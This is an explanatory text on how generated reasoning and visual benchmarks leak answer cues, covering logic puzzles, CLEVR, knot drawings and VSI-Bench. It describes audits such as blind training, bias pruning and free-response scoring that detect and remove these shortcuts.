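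Vompa and Tammet edited puzzles instead of discarding them. Their program gives almost every puzzle a twin with the opposite answer. It removes rules or facts until a proof fails, or adds a rule that completes one. It then makes other changes to keep the overall counts similar. In the combined data, the two correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.13.

They point out that a model could still learn to tell original puzzles from edited ones. It could then use the number of rules as a cue again, because that number predicts "true" in the originals and "false" in the edited puzzles.

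Vompa and Tammet also found that a common way of balancing difficulty creates a cue to the answer. For a provable query, the number of steps is the length of the shortest proof. For an unprovable one, a designer has to decide how to count the steps of a failed search. Earlier work counted backwards from the query. Most of the unprovable puzzles were then shallow when measured forwards from the facts, so a long chain of deductions suggested that the answer was "true". Vompa and Tammet counted forwards for both provable and unprovable queries.

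The edited twins raised the accuracy of small models trained from scratch by about 7 points on answers-first puzzles when the models also learned to write out their steps. Without that training, the twins made no clear difference on puzzles as deep as those in the training set.

BERT's scores are now outdated as a measure of what language models can do. Qwen 3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, solved over 90 percent of Vompa and Tammet's puzzles from both generators when it could write out its reasoning. When open models of about this size had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell to about 50 percent on answers-first puzzles with two or more steps. Zhang and colleagues' study is still good evidence that a network trained on generated items can learn patterns specific to their generator, but it isn't good evidence that language models can't solve such puzzles.

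Newer generators still have this flaw. In *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a paragraph of premises and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The true and false statements affirm or deny the paragraph's conclusion, so their content always appears in the paragraph. The generator took the uncertain statements from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that answers "uncertain" if the statement's content is missing from the paragraph and otherwise looks for negating phrases. It scored 71.8 percent from the text alone and 79.6 percent with access to the generator's symbols, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. The higher score exceeds those of seven of the ten models they tested.

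A blind test had not revealed the problem, because GPT-4 scored 33.7 percent when given the statements without the premises. But a simple classifier trained on the statements alone scored 63.2 percent, because the generator used phrases like "the claim that … holds true" in nearly all true and false statements but in only 38 percent of the uncertain ones. A model not trained on these statements would not be expected to connect this wording with the answer.

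Chen and colleagues then looked only at items on which their program was wrong. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 88.8 to 83.2 percent and Llama3-70B's from 64.6 to 49.1 percent. These drops somewhat overstate the effect of the shortcut, because few of the remaining items have the answer "uncertain", and every model did best on items with that answer.

### How CLEVR balances its answers

Generators of questions about pictures have the same problem. If most questions of one kind have the answer "yes", a solver can do well without looking at the picture. The spatial tests VSI-Bench and CV-Bench also have this weakness. In CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues used rejection sampling, generating more questions than needed and discarding some of those with common answers until the answers within each question family were about equally frequent.

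In an invented example, a question family asks "Are there any cubes?" or, with a colour added, "Are there any red cubes?", and the generator produces 500 of each. To balance the answers, the generator discards a third of the "yes" questions at random.

| Question | Yes, before | No, before | Yes, after | No, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a colour | 450 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| With a colour | 150 | 350 | 100 | 350 |
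| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The rejection balanced the answers across the family as a whole but left the link between wording and answer intact. A solver who always says "yes" is now right 50 percent of the time, down from 60 percent. But a solver who says "yes" when no colour is mentioned and "no" otherwise is right on 650 of the 800 remaining questions, or 81 percent, compared with 80 percent before.

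The pattern is realistic because a more specific description fits fewer objects. A scene of six random CLEVR objects has a 91 percent chance of containing at least one cube, 1 − (2/3)⁶, but a 23 percent chance of containing at least one red cube, 1 − (23/24)⁶.

The generator could balance each row of the table separately, but it would keep only 400 of the 1,000 questions. A family with many slots has far more combinations to balance, which leads to the same increasing difficulty that Zhang and colleagues found.

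Johnson and colleagues tested whether the wording of a question helps predict its answer, using two baselines that worked without the picture. One always gave the most common answer for the type of question, and the other was a small neural network given only the question. On questions about an object's attributes, both scored close to chance, which is 50 percent for size and material, 12.5 percent for colour and 33.3 percent for shape. They also scored about 50 percent on questions about whether two objects share an attribute, so the wording of all these questions was almost no help in predicting the answer. Wording is more of a problem in questions about whether something exists, as the example shows.

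Neither baseline could detect cues in the picture, such as the number of objects. Adding an object to a scene can never make "there is a red cube" false, so the statement is more likely to be true of random scenes with more objects. A random scene with three objects contains a red cube 12 percent of the time, and one with ten objects 35 percent. Balancing the answers across a whole family doesn't remove this difference, so a solver could beat chance by judging how full the picture looks. An experimenter could test for this by training a model on only the question and the number of objects.

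### Two ways to draw a knot

The way a generator draws its pictures can also reveal the answer, and this may happen in TACIT's knot task. The solver sees a drawing of a closed loop of string, with gaps that show which strand passes underneath at each crossing. The solver must decide whether the loop is a true knot or an unknot, which can be untangled into a plain circle without cutting it. In one version, the solver draws a green or red badge instead of choosing one, so there are no options to compare.

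According to Medeiros, the program makes unknots and true knots differently. For an unknot, it starts with a circle and inserts small loops, each adding one crossing. For a true knot, it uses formulas for torus knots, curves that wind regularly around a doughnut shape. If the drawings follow this description, a circle with small loops is an unknot and a regular, interwoven curve is a true knot. The solver wouldn't need to check which strand is on top at any crossing, because such a loop untwists either way.

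The coloured dots may be an even simpler cue. TACIT marks each crossing with a blue or red dot according to its sign, which depends on the directions of the two strands. In the standard drawing of a torus knot, all the crossings have the same sign, so the dots are all one colour. If the program chooses the sign of each added loop at random, most unknots have dots of both colours.

A solver could then answer "knot" for one colour and "unknot" for two. The easy, medium and hard puzzles have 3, 6 and 10 crossings, so the chance that an unknot's dots all match by accident is 1/4, 1/32 and 1/512 respectively. If half the puzzles are true knots, this strategy would give the right answer on 87.5, 98.4 and 99.9 percent of all puzzles, making the hard puzzles the easiest to solve. It would fail on the figure-eight knot, because the standard drawing of that knot has two crossings of each sign. Medeiros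 lists the figure-eight with the torus knots, although it isn't one.

These are deductions from the published description, and the program may vary its drawings in ways the description doesn't mention.

A simple test could confirm that the drawing style reveals the answer. An experimenter would remove the dots and close the gaps at the crossings, so that the pictures no longer show which strand is on top, then train an image classifier on some of the puzzles and test it on the rest. The outline alone should not determine the answer. For example, the usual drawing of the trefoil, the simplest true knot, has three crossings, so there are eight ways to choose the upper strands. Two of them give a trefoil and six give an unknot. If the generator used the same outlines equally often for both classes, the classifier should score about 50 percent, and a much higher score would show that the drawing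 style reveals the class.

A second test would show whether a particular model relies on the style. The experimenter could switch one crossing in each trefoil to make it an unknot, and add small loops to true knots. A model that judges by style would get many of these wrong. The dots would have to be removed here too, because three dots of one colour on the trefoil's outline always indicate a true knot.

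A larger variety of knots makes such cues less likely. *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (Liu and Liu, 2026) introduces KnotBench, which has 858,318 images based on 1,951 different knots with 3 to 19 crossings. Its answers are checked with Regina, a topology program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each attempted the 14 tasks with and without extended reasoning, and 15 of the 56 scores were no better than a random baseline. Those models evidently found no easy cue in many of the tasks, though a model trained on the images still might.

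### Rewriting the picture as text

A solver can also avoid visual reasoning by transcribing the picture. Suppose a car park puzzle uses a six-by-six grid, and each car fills whole squares. A model can write the board as six lines of six characters, with one letter per car and a dot for each empty square. It can then plan the moves from this text without the picture.

A solver that uses transcription finds a real solution and could solve new boards in the same way, whereas the other cues in this section only help it guess. Whether transcription is a shortcut depends on what the test is for, because the test still measures planning but no longer measures the ability to picture moves in the mind.

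Zeller and colleagues designed MENTISOCULI to test mental imagery, so they tried to make the puzzles inefficient to transcribe into text. Their guidelines rule out grids that can be described in a short text and call for complex shapes, fine detail or movements that don't follow a grid. In their Rush Hour puzzles, the cars stand at an angle and can be anywhere in the car park. To tell whether two cars will collide, a solver working from text has to calculate from their positions, sizes and directions.

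This makes transcription harder but doesn't prevent it. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did well when they received these measurements as a list, so transcription fails only because they could not read the measurements off the picture accurately enough. A model with better vision might be able to. In Sliding Puzzle, the pieces still lie on a grid, so once a solver has recognised where each piece of the photograph belongs, it can number the pieces and plan the remaining moves in text.

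TACIT has very little text because it is meant to test visual reasoning rather than language. But several of its tasks use regular grids. In one, the solver sees a grid of coloured cells and a table of rules for changing them, and has to draw the grid after a number of steps. The hard puzzles have 32 × 32 cells and five steps, or 5,120 cell updates. Working these out by eye would be very tedious, but a short program can do it almost instantly. TACIT's own scoring program reads the solver's grid by sampling the colour at the centre of each cell, and a model that can run code could read the puzzle the same way.

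Knot diagrams are harder to transcribe, although they too can be written as a short string of symbols. When Liu and Liu asked for such strings, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5 produced any that were strictly correct. Even with lenient decoding, the strings decoded to the right knot in at most 4 of 100 items. Newer models have since overtaken both, so a designer who relies on this difficulty would need to repeat the test with each new model.

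## Finding shortcuts and removing them

A designer can look for such cues before releasing a test. Each of the usual checks deprives the solver of something different, so one check may reveal a shortcut that another misses.

| Check | Procedure | What a bad result suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test without training | Hide the picture or stem from a finished model | A score above chance means the model can already answer without it | Cues that a solver has to learn from similar items |
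| Blind test with training | Train a model on some of the items with the picture or stem hidden, then test it on the rest | A large gain from training means the items share patterns that predict the answer | Cues in the hidden part |
| Held-out structures | Keep some rules or values out of the training items and test on those | A sharp drop means the solver learned something narrower than the rule | Cues that all the generator's items share |
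| Free response | Remove the options | A sharp drop means the options were helping, or the solver can't produce an answer in the required form | Cues in the stem |

### Training a model on the test set

Brown and colleagues recommend that designers train a model on the test itself, which would normally be cheating, to find out how much of the test it can learn to answer without the pictures. They call this procedure the Test-set Stress-Test.

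1. Split the questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and right answers of four folds, without any pictures. Brown and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen2-7B.
3. Have the trained model answer the questions in the remaining fold, also without pictures.
4. Repeat this until each fold has been left out once, starting from the original model each time.
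5. Average the scores and subtract the score of the same model before training.

Every question thus gets a score from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model assigns to the right option. Numerical answers can get partial credit. *ReTAC* (2026), which uses the same measure, describes ten limits on the error, from 5 to 50 percent in steps of 5. The score is the share of these limits that the answer falls within. If a bed is 200 cm long and the model answers 224, the error is 12 percent, so the answer falls within the eight limits from 15 percent upwards and scores 0.8.

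The subtraction in the last step separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the test. Brown and colleagues applied the procedure to five tests. VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of real rooms, and CV-Bench, which covers objects in pictures, both use question templates, much as CLEVR does. The other three are less uniform. VideoMME covers videos, MMMU tests specialist knowledge, and MMStar contains questions that its designers selected because they require the image.

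| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

In a blind test without training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as on MMStar. Training then added 13.6 points on those questions and only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the test without training would not have shown. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores.

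On MMMU, by contrast, training on the test's text barely improved Qwen2-7B's score, which supports the view that GPT-4o's success without images comes from knowledge rather than from patterns in the test. But the gain was 5.4 points when Brown and colleagues counted right answers instead of averaging probabilities. The CV-Bench gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points when they repeated the training or split the questions differently. Small gains are therefore hard to interpret, and a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

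The cost is no obstacle. All five rounds took about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on a single graphics processor.

### Why the text was enough

The cues that Brown and colleagues found are mostly simple. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2, so a model that always answers 2 gets full marks for these and partial credit for others. For example, if the right answer is 3, the error is 33 percent and the score is 0.4. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, a book was the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included one, and a bookcase in none of 42.

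The answer to a question about size is predictable when objects of that kind hardly vary in size. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench are 90.4 cm long on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model that always answers 90 is usually within 5 percent. Radiators average 146 cm with a standard deviation of 110 cm, so their average is little help. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, on features such as the kind of object and its average size in the training folds. It scored 61.4 percent on the size questions, compared with 29.9 percent for a baseline built on frequent answers. Nearly all of its predictions were based on the average size.

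Some of these regularities are facts about the world, and a person would use them too. Anyone who has bought a dishwasher can estimate its size without looking, so a question about a dishwasher's size doesn't test whether the solver can judge size from a video, as it is supposed to.

*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) tested the same weakness by calculating average object and room sizes from VSI-Bench's answers and adding them to the prompt. With the videos unchanged, these averages raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B's score on questions about the distance between objects from 0.14 to 0.61.

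Models can also learn the cues without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 questions about other rooms, then trained the video-understanding model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A developer who looked only at the score with video would have concluded that the model had become much better at judging space.

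An audit can exaggerate the problem if questions about the same scene are in different folds, because a model may remember facts about that scene rather than learn a general pattern. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in one fold, the language model's gain fell from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8 percent, mostly on questions about the order in which objects appear.

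The audit can also leak answers through the forest's features. The forest may use how often each object was the right answer in the training folds, but it must not use how often the current question's right answer was right in those folds, because looking that up requires knowing the answer. Brown and colleagues suggest checking for such mistakes by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold, which should not change any of the features for its questions.

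### Pruning in rounds

Besides measuring the whole test, the procedure gives each question a bias score, which is how well the blind model did on that question when it was held out. A designer can use these scores to decide which questions to rewrite or remove. Brown and colleagues adapted an earlier filtering method into a loop called Iterative Bias Pruning. It scores all the questions, removes a batch of those with the highest scores, retrains the blind model on the rest and repeats. The loop stops when it has removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

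The retraining matters because each removal changes which answers are common. Suppose a test has 100 counting questions, of which 60 have the answer 2, 20 the answer 3 and 20 the answer 4. A blind model learns to answer 2 and scores 60 percent. If the designer removes all 60 at once, a model can score 50 percent on the rest by always answering 3. If the designer removes ten at a time, four batches leave 20 questions with each answer, and no constant answer scores more than a third.

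To judge whether pruning worked, Brown and colleagues compare a model's score with the video to its score without it. The gap should widen if pruning mainly removes questions that the model could answer without the video. Because removing any questions will change the scores slightly, they also remove the same number at random, several times, to measure how much change to expect when the choice of questions doesn't matter.

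The audit found little to remove from MMMU, and the control gave the expected result. Pruning 100 of its 900 questions moved one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the 4.6 to 8.8 range from random removals. However, the same model's gap also hardly changed on the pruned VSI-Bench, so this is weak evidence that the method has little effect on sound tests.

### VSI-Bench with half its questions removed

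Brown and colleagues created VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version of VSI-Bench they released, using separate filters for each type of question instead of this loop. The filters used only statistics about the answers. One, for example, is based on how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54 percent. The table shows LLaVA-Video-7B's scores before and after training on the 10,000 similar questions.

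| Test | Model | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original | After training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Debiased | Before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Debiased | After training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Pruning lowered the trained model's blind score by 12.7 points and its score with video by 8.4. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas random removal left it at 12.4 on average. For Cambrian-S, another model trained for spatial questions, the gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0, compared with 19.4 for random removal. These two models had the highest blind scores before pruning. For the other five, the gap changed by −0.5 to 2.2 points, perhaps because they had learned fewer of the cues.

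The debiased test still has many cues that don't depend on the video. Training on similar questions raises the score with video by 17.4 points and the score without video by 11.7, about two thirds as much. On the original test, the gain without video was more than nine tenths of the gain with it.

The filters also changed what the test measures. VSI-Bench has easy, medium and hard questions about the direction of one object from another. The filters removed 2 percent of the easy ones, 86 percent of the medium ones and 69 percent of the hard ones, so easy questions rose from 22 to 55 percent of the direction questions. Only 54 medium questions remain, too few for a precise score. Brown and colleagues therefore present the result as a separate test, which shouldn't replace the original in comparisons over time. *ReTAC* averages the scores of eight tasks with equal weight, which stops the tasks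 with the most remaining questions from dominating the average. But it treats all direction questions as one task, so that task is still easier than before.

Researchers already cite scores on the pruned test as evidence that their models don't rely on shortcuts. The two models in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) score 62.7 and 63.3 on the original VSI-Bench and 6.3 points lower on the debiased version. The paper interprets this small drop as a sign of real spatial understanding. But in Brown and colleagues' data, LLaVA-OneVision-7B also dropped by 6.3 points, from 35.9 to 29.6, and it had one of the lowest blind scores. The remaining questions may just be harder. Blind scores on both versions would be much better evidence than the size of the drop.

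### Filters written by hand and automated pruning

Brown and colleagues also pruned VSI-Bench automatically, using the forest's bias scores. The table gives the gap of the trained LLaVA-Video-7B after each method.

| Method | Questions removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 0% | 12.4 |
| Automated, ranking all questions of the same answer format together | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Automated, removing the same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
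| Automated, removing as many of each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

Random removal gave gaps of 12.2 to 12.4, so automated pruning within each question type helped, but only about half as much as the hand-written filters. Copying the number of questions the filters removed from each type added only about half a point, so most of their advantage must come from which questions they removed within each type.

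Ranking the questions by answer format produced no improvement by this measure, although the average bias score fell steadily as pruning went on. A designer who checked only the probe's scores would have thought the method was working.

The choice of probe also affects which questions are removed. The language model's 200 removals and the forest's 1,000 had only 68 questions in common, compared with about 39 expected for random selections of the same sizes. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, about 60 percent of the 1,000 most suspicious questions stayed the same. Hand-written filters avoid this dependence, but someone must first notice the cue. Automated scores may therefore be best used to point designers to suspicious questions, so that they can work out the cause and write a filter or change the template.

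### Keeping rules out of the training items

A blind test can't show whether a solver that looks at the whole item has learned the intended rule. To check that, the designer can train a network on some structures and test it on others, as Barrett and colleagues did with the triples that define their matrices.

The Procedurally Generated Matrices dataset has eight versions, one of which is an ordinary split with nothing new in the test items. The table compares the best network tested on items like those it trained on and on the test items. Chance accuracy is 12.5 percent.

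| What is new in the test items | Items like the training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Shades and sizes in between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Pairs of familiar triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Pairs of attributes that have rules | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Triples, such as a familiar relation on a different attribute | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Shades and sizes beyond the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% |
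| Rules for the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Rules for the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The network performed fairly well on new combinations of familiar triples. For instance, a test item might combine a progression on the number of shapes with an XOR on lines, when each had appeared in training only with other rules. The network failed almost completely when a familiar relation governed an attribute that had never had a rule in training. On the last two splits, its accuracy matched that of the network given only the options.

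Failure on these splits shows that the network didn't learn a general idea of XOR or progression, but not that it was exploiting a flaw in the items. In the training items for the last split, the colour of a shape never followed a rule and often varied at random, so it was correct to learn to ignore it. Barrett and colleagues think that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly manage it with the colour of shapes. That may be true, but unlike the network, no person has first solved a huge number of puzzles in which the colour of shapes was irrelevant.

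Another possible explanation for the failure on unfamiliar shades and sizes, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, is that the network could not recognise the new values. The training items used only the lower half of each range and the test items only the upper half. A designer could test this by including the missing shades in training items whose rules concern something else. If accuracy then recovered, the problem was mostly perceptual.

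Comparisons between the splits are also unreliable because their test items differ in difficulty. For example, the network scored 79 percent on familiar items when colours and sizes had half as many values, because those items are easier. The drop within a row is more informative than the accuracy in the last column, though it too partly reflects which attributes the test items use.

Barrett and colleagues then trained the network to name the relations, objects and attributes in each matrix as well as to choose an answer. Accuracy improved on new combinations of familiar parts, rising from 41.9 to 56.3 percent for pairs of triples and from 27.2 to 51.7 percent for pairs of attributes. It stayed close to chance, at 13.0 percent, on rules for the colour of shapes, which were absent from training.

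A network can also pass a held-out split by using a shortcut, because the same generator produces the items on both sides of the split. If every distractor differed from the right answer in one attribute, counting would work as well on new rules as on familiar ones, and a network that only counted would pass all eight versions. A test set from a different generator is a harder check. In the logic puzzles of Zhang and colleagues, it revealed failures that new puzzles from the same generator did not. *Beyond 3D VQAs* applied a similar check to spatial questions and found that training improved scores on VSI-Bench but lowered them by up to 7.7 percent on three other spatial tests. Its researchers conclude that the models memorised patterns specific to the training data, though tests with other formats and tasks may also require different skills.

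Held-out splits are most useful for networks that learn only from the designer's items, as the 2018 networks did. A designer can't withhold XOR from a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

### Removing the options

Free response eliminates every cue in the options. The idea is old, but scoring the answers used to be laborious. Becker and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people drew the missing cell by hand and someone had to judge each drawing. An ambiguous sketch could be impossible to score objectively.

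DESIGMA, the test in which people build the missing cell, solves this with a construction kit. It shows 24 symbols under the matrix in six groups of four, such as a square in each of the four corners. Clicking a symbol adds it to the empty cell, and clicking it again removes it. The computer only has to compare the chosen symbols with the correct ones. There are 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) possible answers, so a random guess is almost certain to be wrong. The bank of 220 free items by Koch and colleagues works the same way with 20 symbols.

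The best evidence for having people build the answer comes from an experiment by Becker and colleagues. Scores on the same stems correlated more strongly with general intelligence when people built the answer than when they chose it from a set of options. Becker and colleagues note that they couldn't directly observe whether anyone still used elimination.

Later evidence is more modest. *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices* (Weber, Jelen and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of construction tests, which report reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.96 and correlations of 0.13 to 0.32 with educational outcomes. HeiQ, which uses crossed multiple-choice options, had a stronger correlation in one small sample, with a magnitude of 0.49. The groups aren't comparable, since several of the construction studies tested students or applicants with a narrow range of grades. But there is no sign that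 building the answer predicts grades better than choosing from a well-designed set of options.

A construction kit also records which rules a person got right. In *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions*, Weber and colleagues gave credit for each rule separately. Among 169 people, this score correlated at −0.18 with final school grades, compared with −0.13 for the number of complete solutions. The difference is small and would not quite be significant in a two-sided test. Partial credit also makes guessing easier. A person who picks symbols at random within one group has a 1 in 16 chance of getting that rule right, which is still lower than the 1 in 5 chance of guessing a typical five-option item.

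The kit itself may help the solver. The four symbols in each group follow one rule and are in the same row of the kit, which shows the solver how to divide a crowded figure into parts. That step accounts for much of the difficulty of matrices. Weber and colleagues suggest testing whether a random order would change the results.

Coaching can also raise scores on free-response tests. In *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) taught 287 people none, some or all of the four rules used in a construction test. The median person taught only the two difficult rules got 95 percent of the rules right, compared with 88 percent without training. People taught all four reached 92 percent, possibly because they paid less attention to the difficult ones. Most participants were already good at the task, so the gain might well be larger in a more typical group.

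### Asking a model to draw the answer

TACIT applies free response to AI models that produce images. Every puzzle has one version in which the model draws the solution and another in which it chooses from five options. In the maze task, a program finds the blue pixels of the drawn path, works out which cells they cross and checks that the path starts and ends in the right places, avoids walls and has no gaps. Any valid route passes. In the matrix task, the program compares the drawn tile with a stored one and requires a structural similarity of at least 0.997, so a model that chose the right triangle but drew it slightly too large might fail.

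Medeiros proposes subtracting the drawing score from the multiple-choice score to measure the difference between constructing a solution and recognising one. The result would be hard to interpret, because a large gap could come from a model that can't solve matrices but counts features among the options, or from one that reasons perfectly but draws imprecisely. A copying task could distinguish these two cases. If the model can't reproduce a tile it is shown, its drawing score is a poor measure of its reasoning.

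Having a model draw its answer doesn't always prevent guessing either. In the knot and network tasks, the program counts only green and red pixels, so a model that always draws a green badge is right whenever the answer is green.

The stem can also contain shortcuts. Suppose every attribute not governed by a rule is constant across a TACIT matrix. In the easy and medium puzzles, whose rules depend only on the column, the missing tile is then identical to the one directly above it. In the hard puzzles, whose rules use the sum of the row and column numbers, it is identical to the middle tile in the top row. A program could therefore solve every puzzle by copying the tile from the position that matches the difficulty level, with or without answer options. A designer can check in minutes whether this works on the released puzzles by submitting each of the eight visible tiles as the answer and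 counting how often it passes.

For many generated items, the solver could also name the attributes of the missing tile, for example "two small upright blue triangles". The generator already stores these values, so scoring would be exact and wouldn't depend on drawing skill. However, this would add language to the test.

### Repairing the generator or pruning its output

Pruning changes one set of items but not the generator. If developers later use the same generator to make training data, models will learn the old cues again. A repair to the generator, such as the new option sets for RAVEN, applies to every later item and doesn't shrink the test. The repair is often simple when a program creates its own scenes. For example, the program can choose each object's size at random, so that knowing the kind of object no longer helps a model guess its size.

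A generator can also make scenes in pairs. Brown and colleagues mention an earlier test, VQA v2, that matched each question with two similar images that have different answers. For the question "Which is closer, the book or the lamp?", a generator can place the book closer in one scene and the lamp closer in the other. A solver that sees only the text has to give the same answer both times, so it scores exactly 50 percent, however much it has trained. Vompa and Tammet's edited logic puzzles follow the same principle.

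Designers have fewer options with real recordings, because they can't vary the size of the dishwashers in a filmed kitchen. They can choose different scenes, drop the question or start again. *ReVSI* (2026) introduces a spatial test whose designers started again after finding ambiguous questions and wrong recorded answers in existing benchmarks. People checked the new questions, including whether the relevant objects are visible in the frames the model receives. The designers acknowledge that this took expensive expert work and would be hard to do on a much larger scale.

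Pruning tends to keep questions with wrong answers, because a blind model can't predict those answers. If a dishwasher's length is mistakenly recorded as 150 cm, the question looks free of shortcuts and stays in the test. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers and pruning removes 540 sound ones, the share with wrong answers rises from 5 to 11 percent.

Pruning can also create new cues. Once a filter removes objects of typical size, the remaining ones are unusually large or small, and a solver could learn to avoid the typical answer. Brown and colleagues warn about such effects but did not repeat their stress test on the pruned VSI-Bench. They recommend repeating it on any later version, with all the questions about a scene in the same fold.

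A repaired generator needs a new audit too. Designers have an advantage over those who work with real recordings because they can generate a large extra batch of items and train the probe on far more examples than the test contains. A probe that sees only the questions can't detect that crowded pictures tend to have the answer "yes", so designers have to train several probes, each with a different part of the item hidden. Even then, they may miss a cue that combines parts no single probe sees together, such as a word in the question and a colour in the picture.
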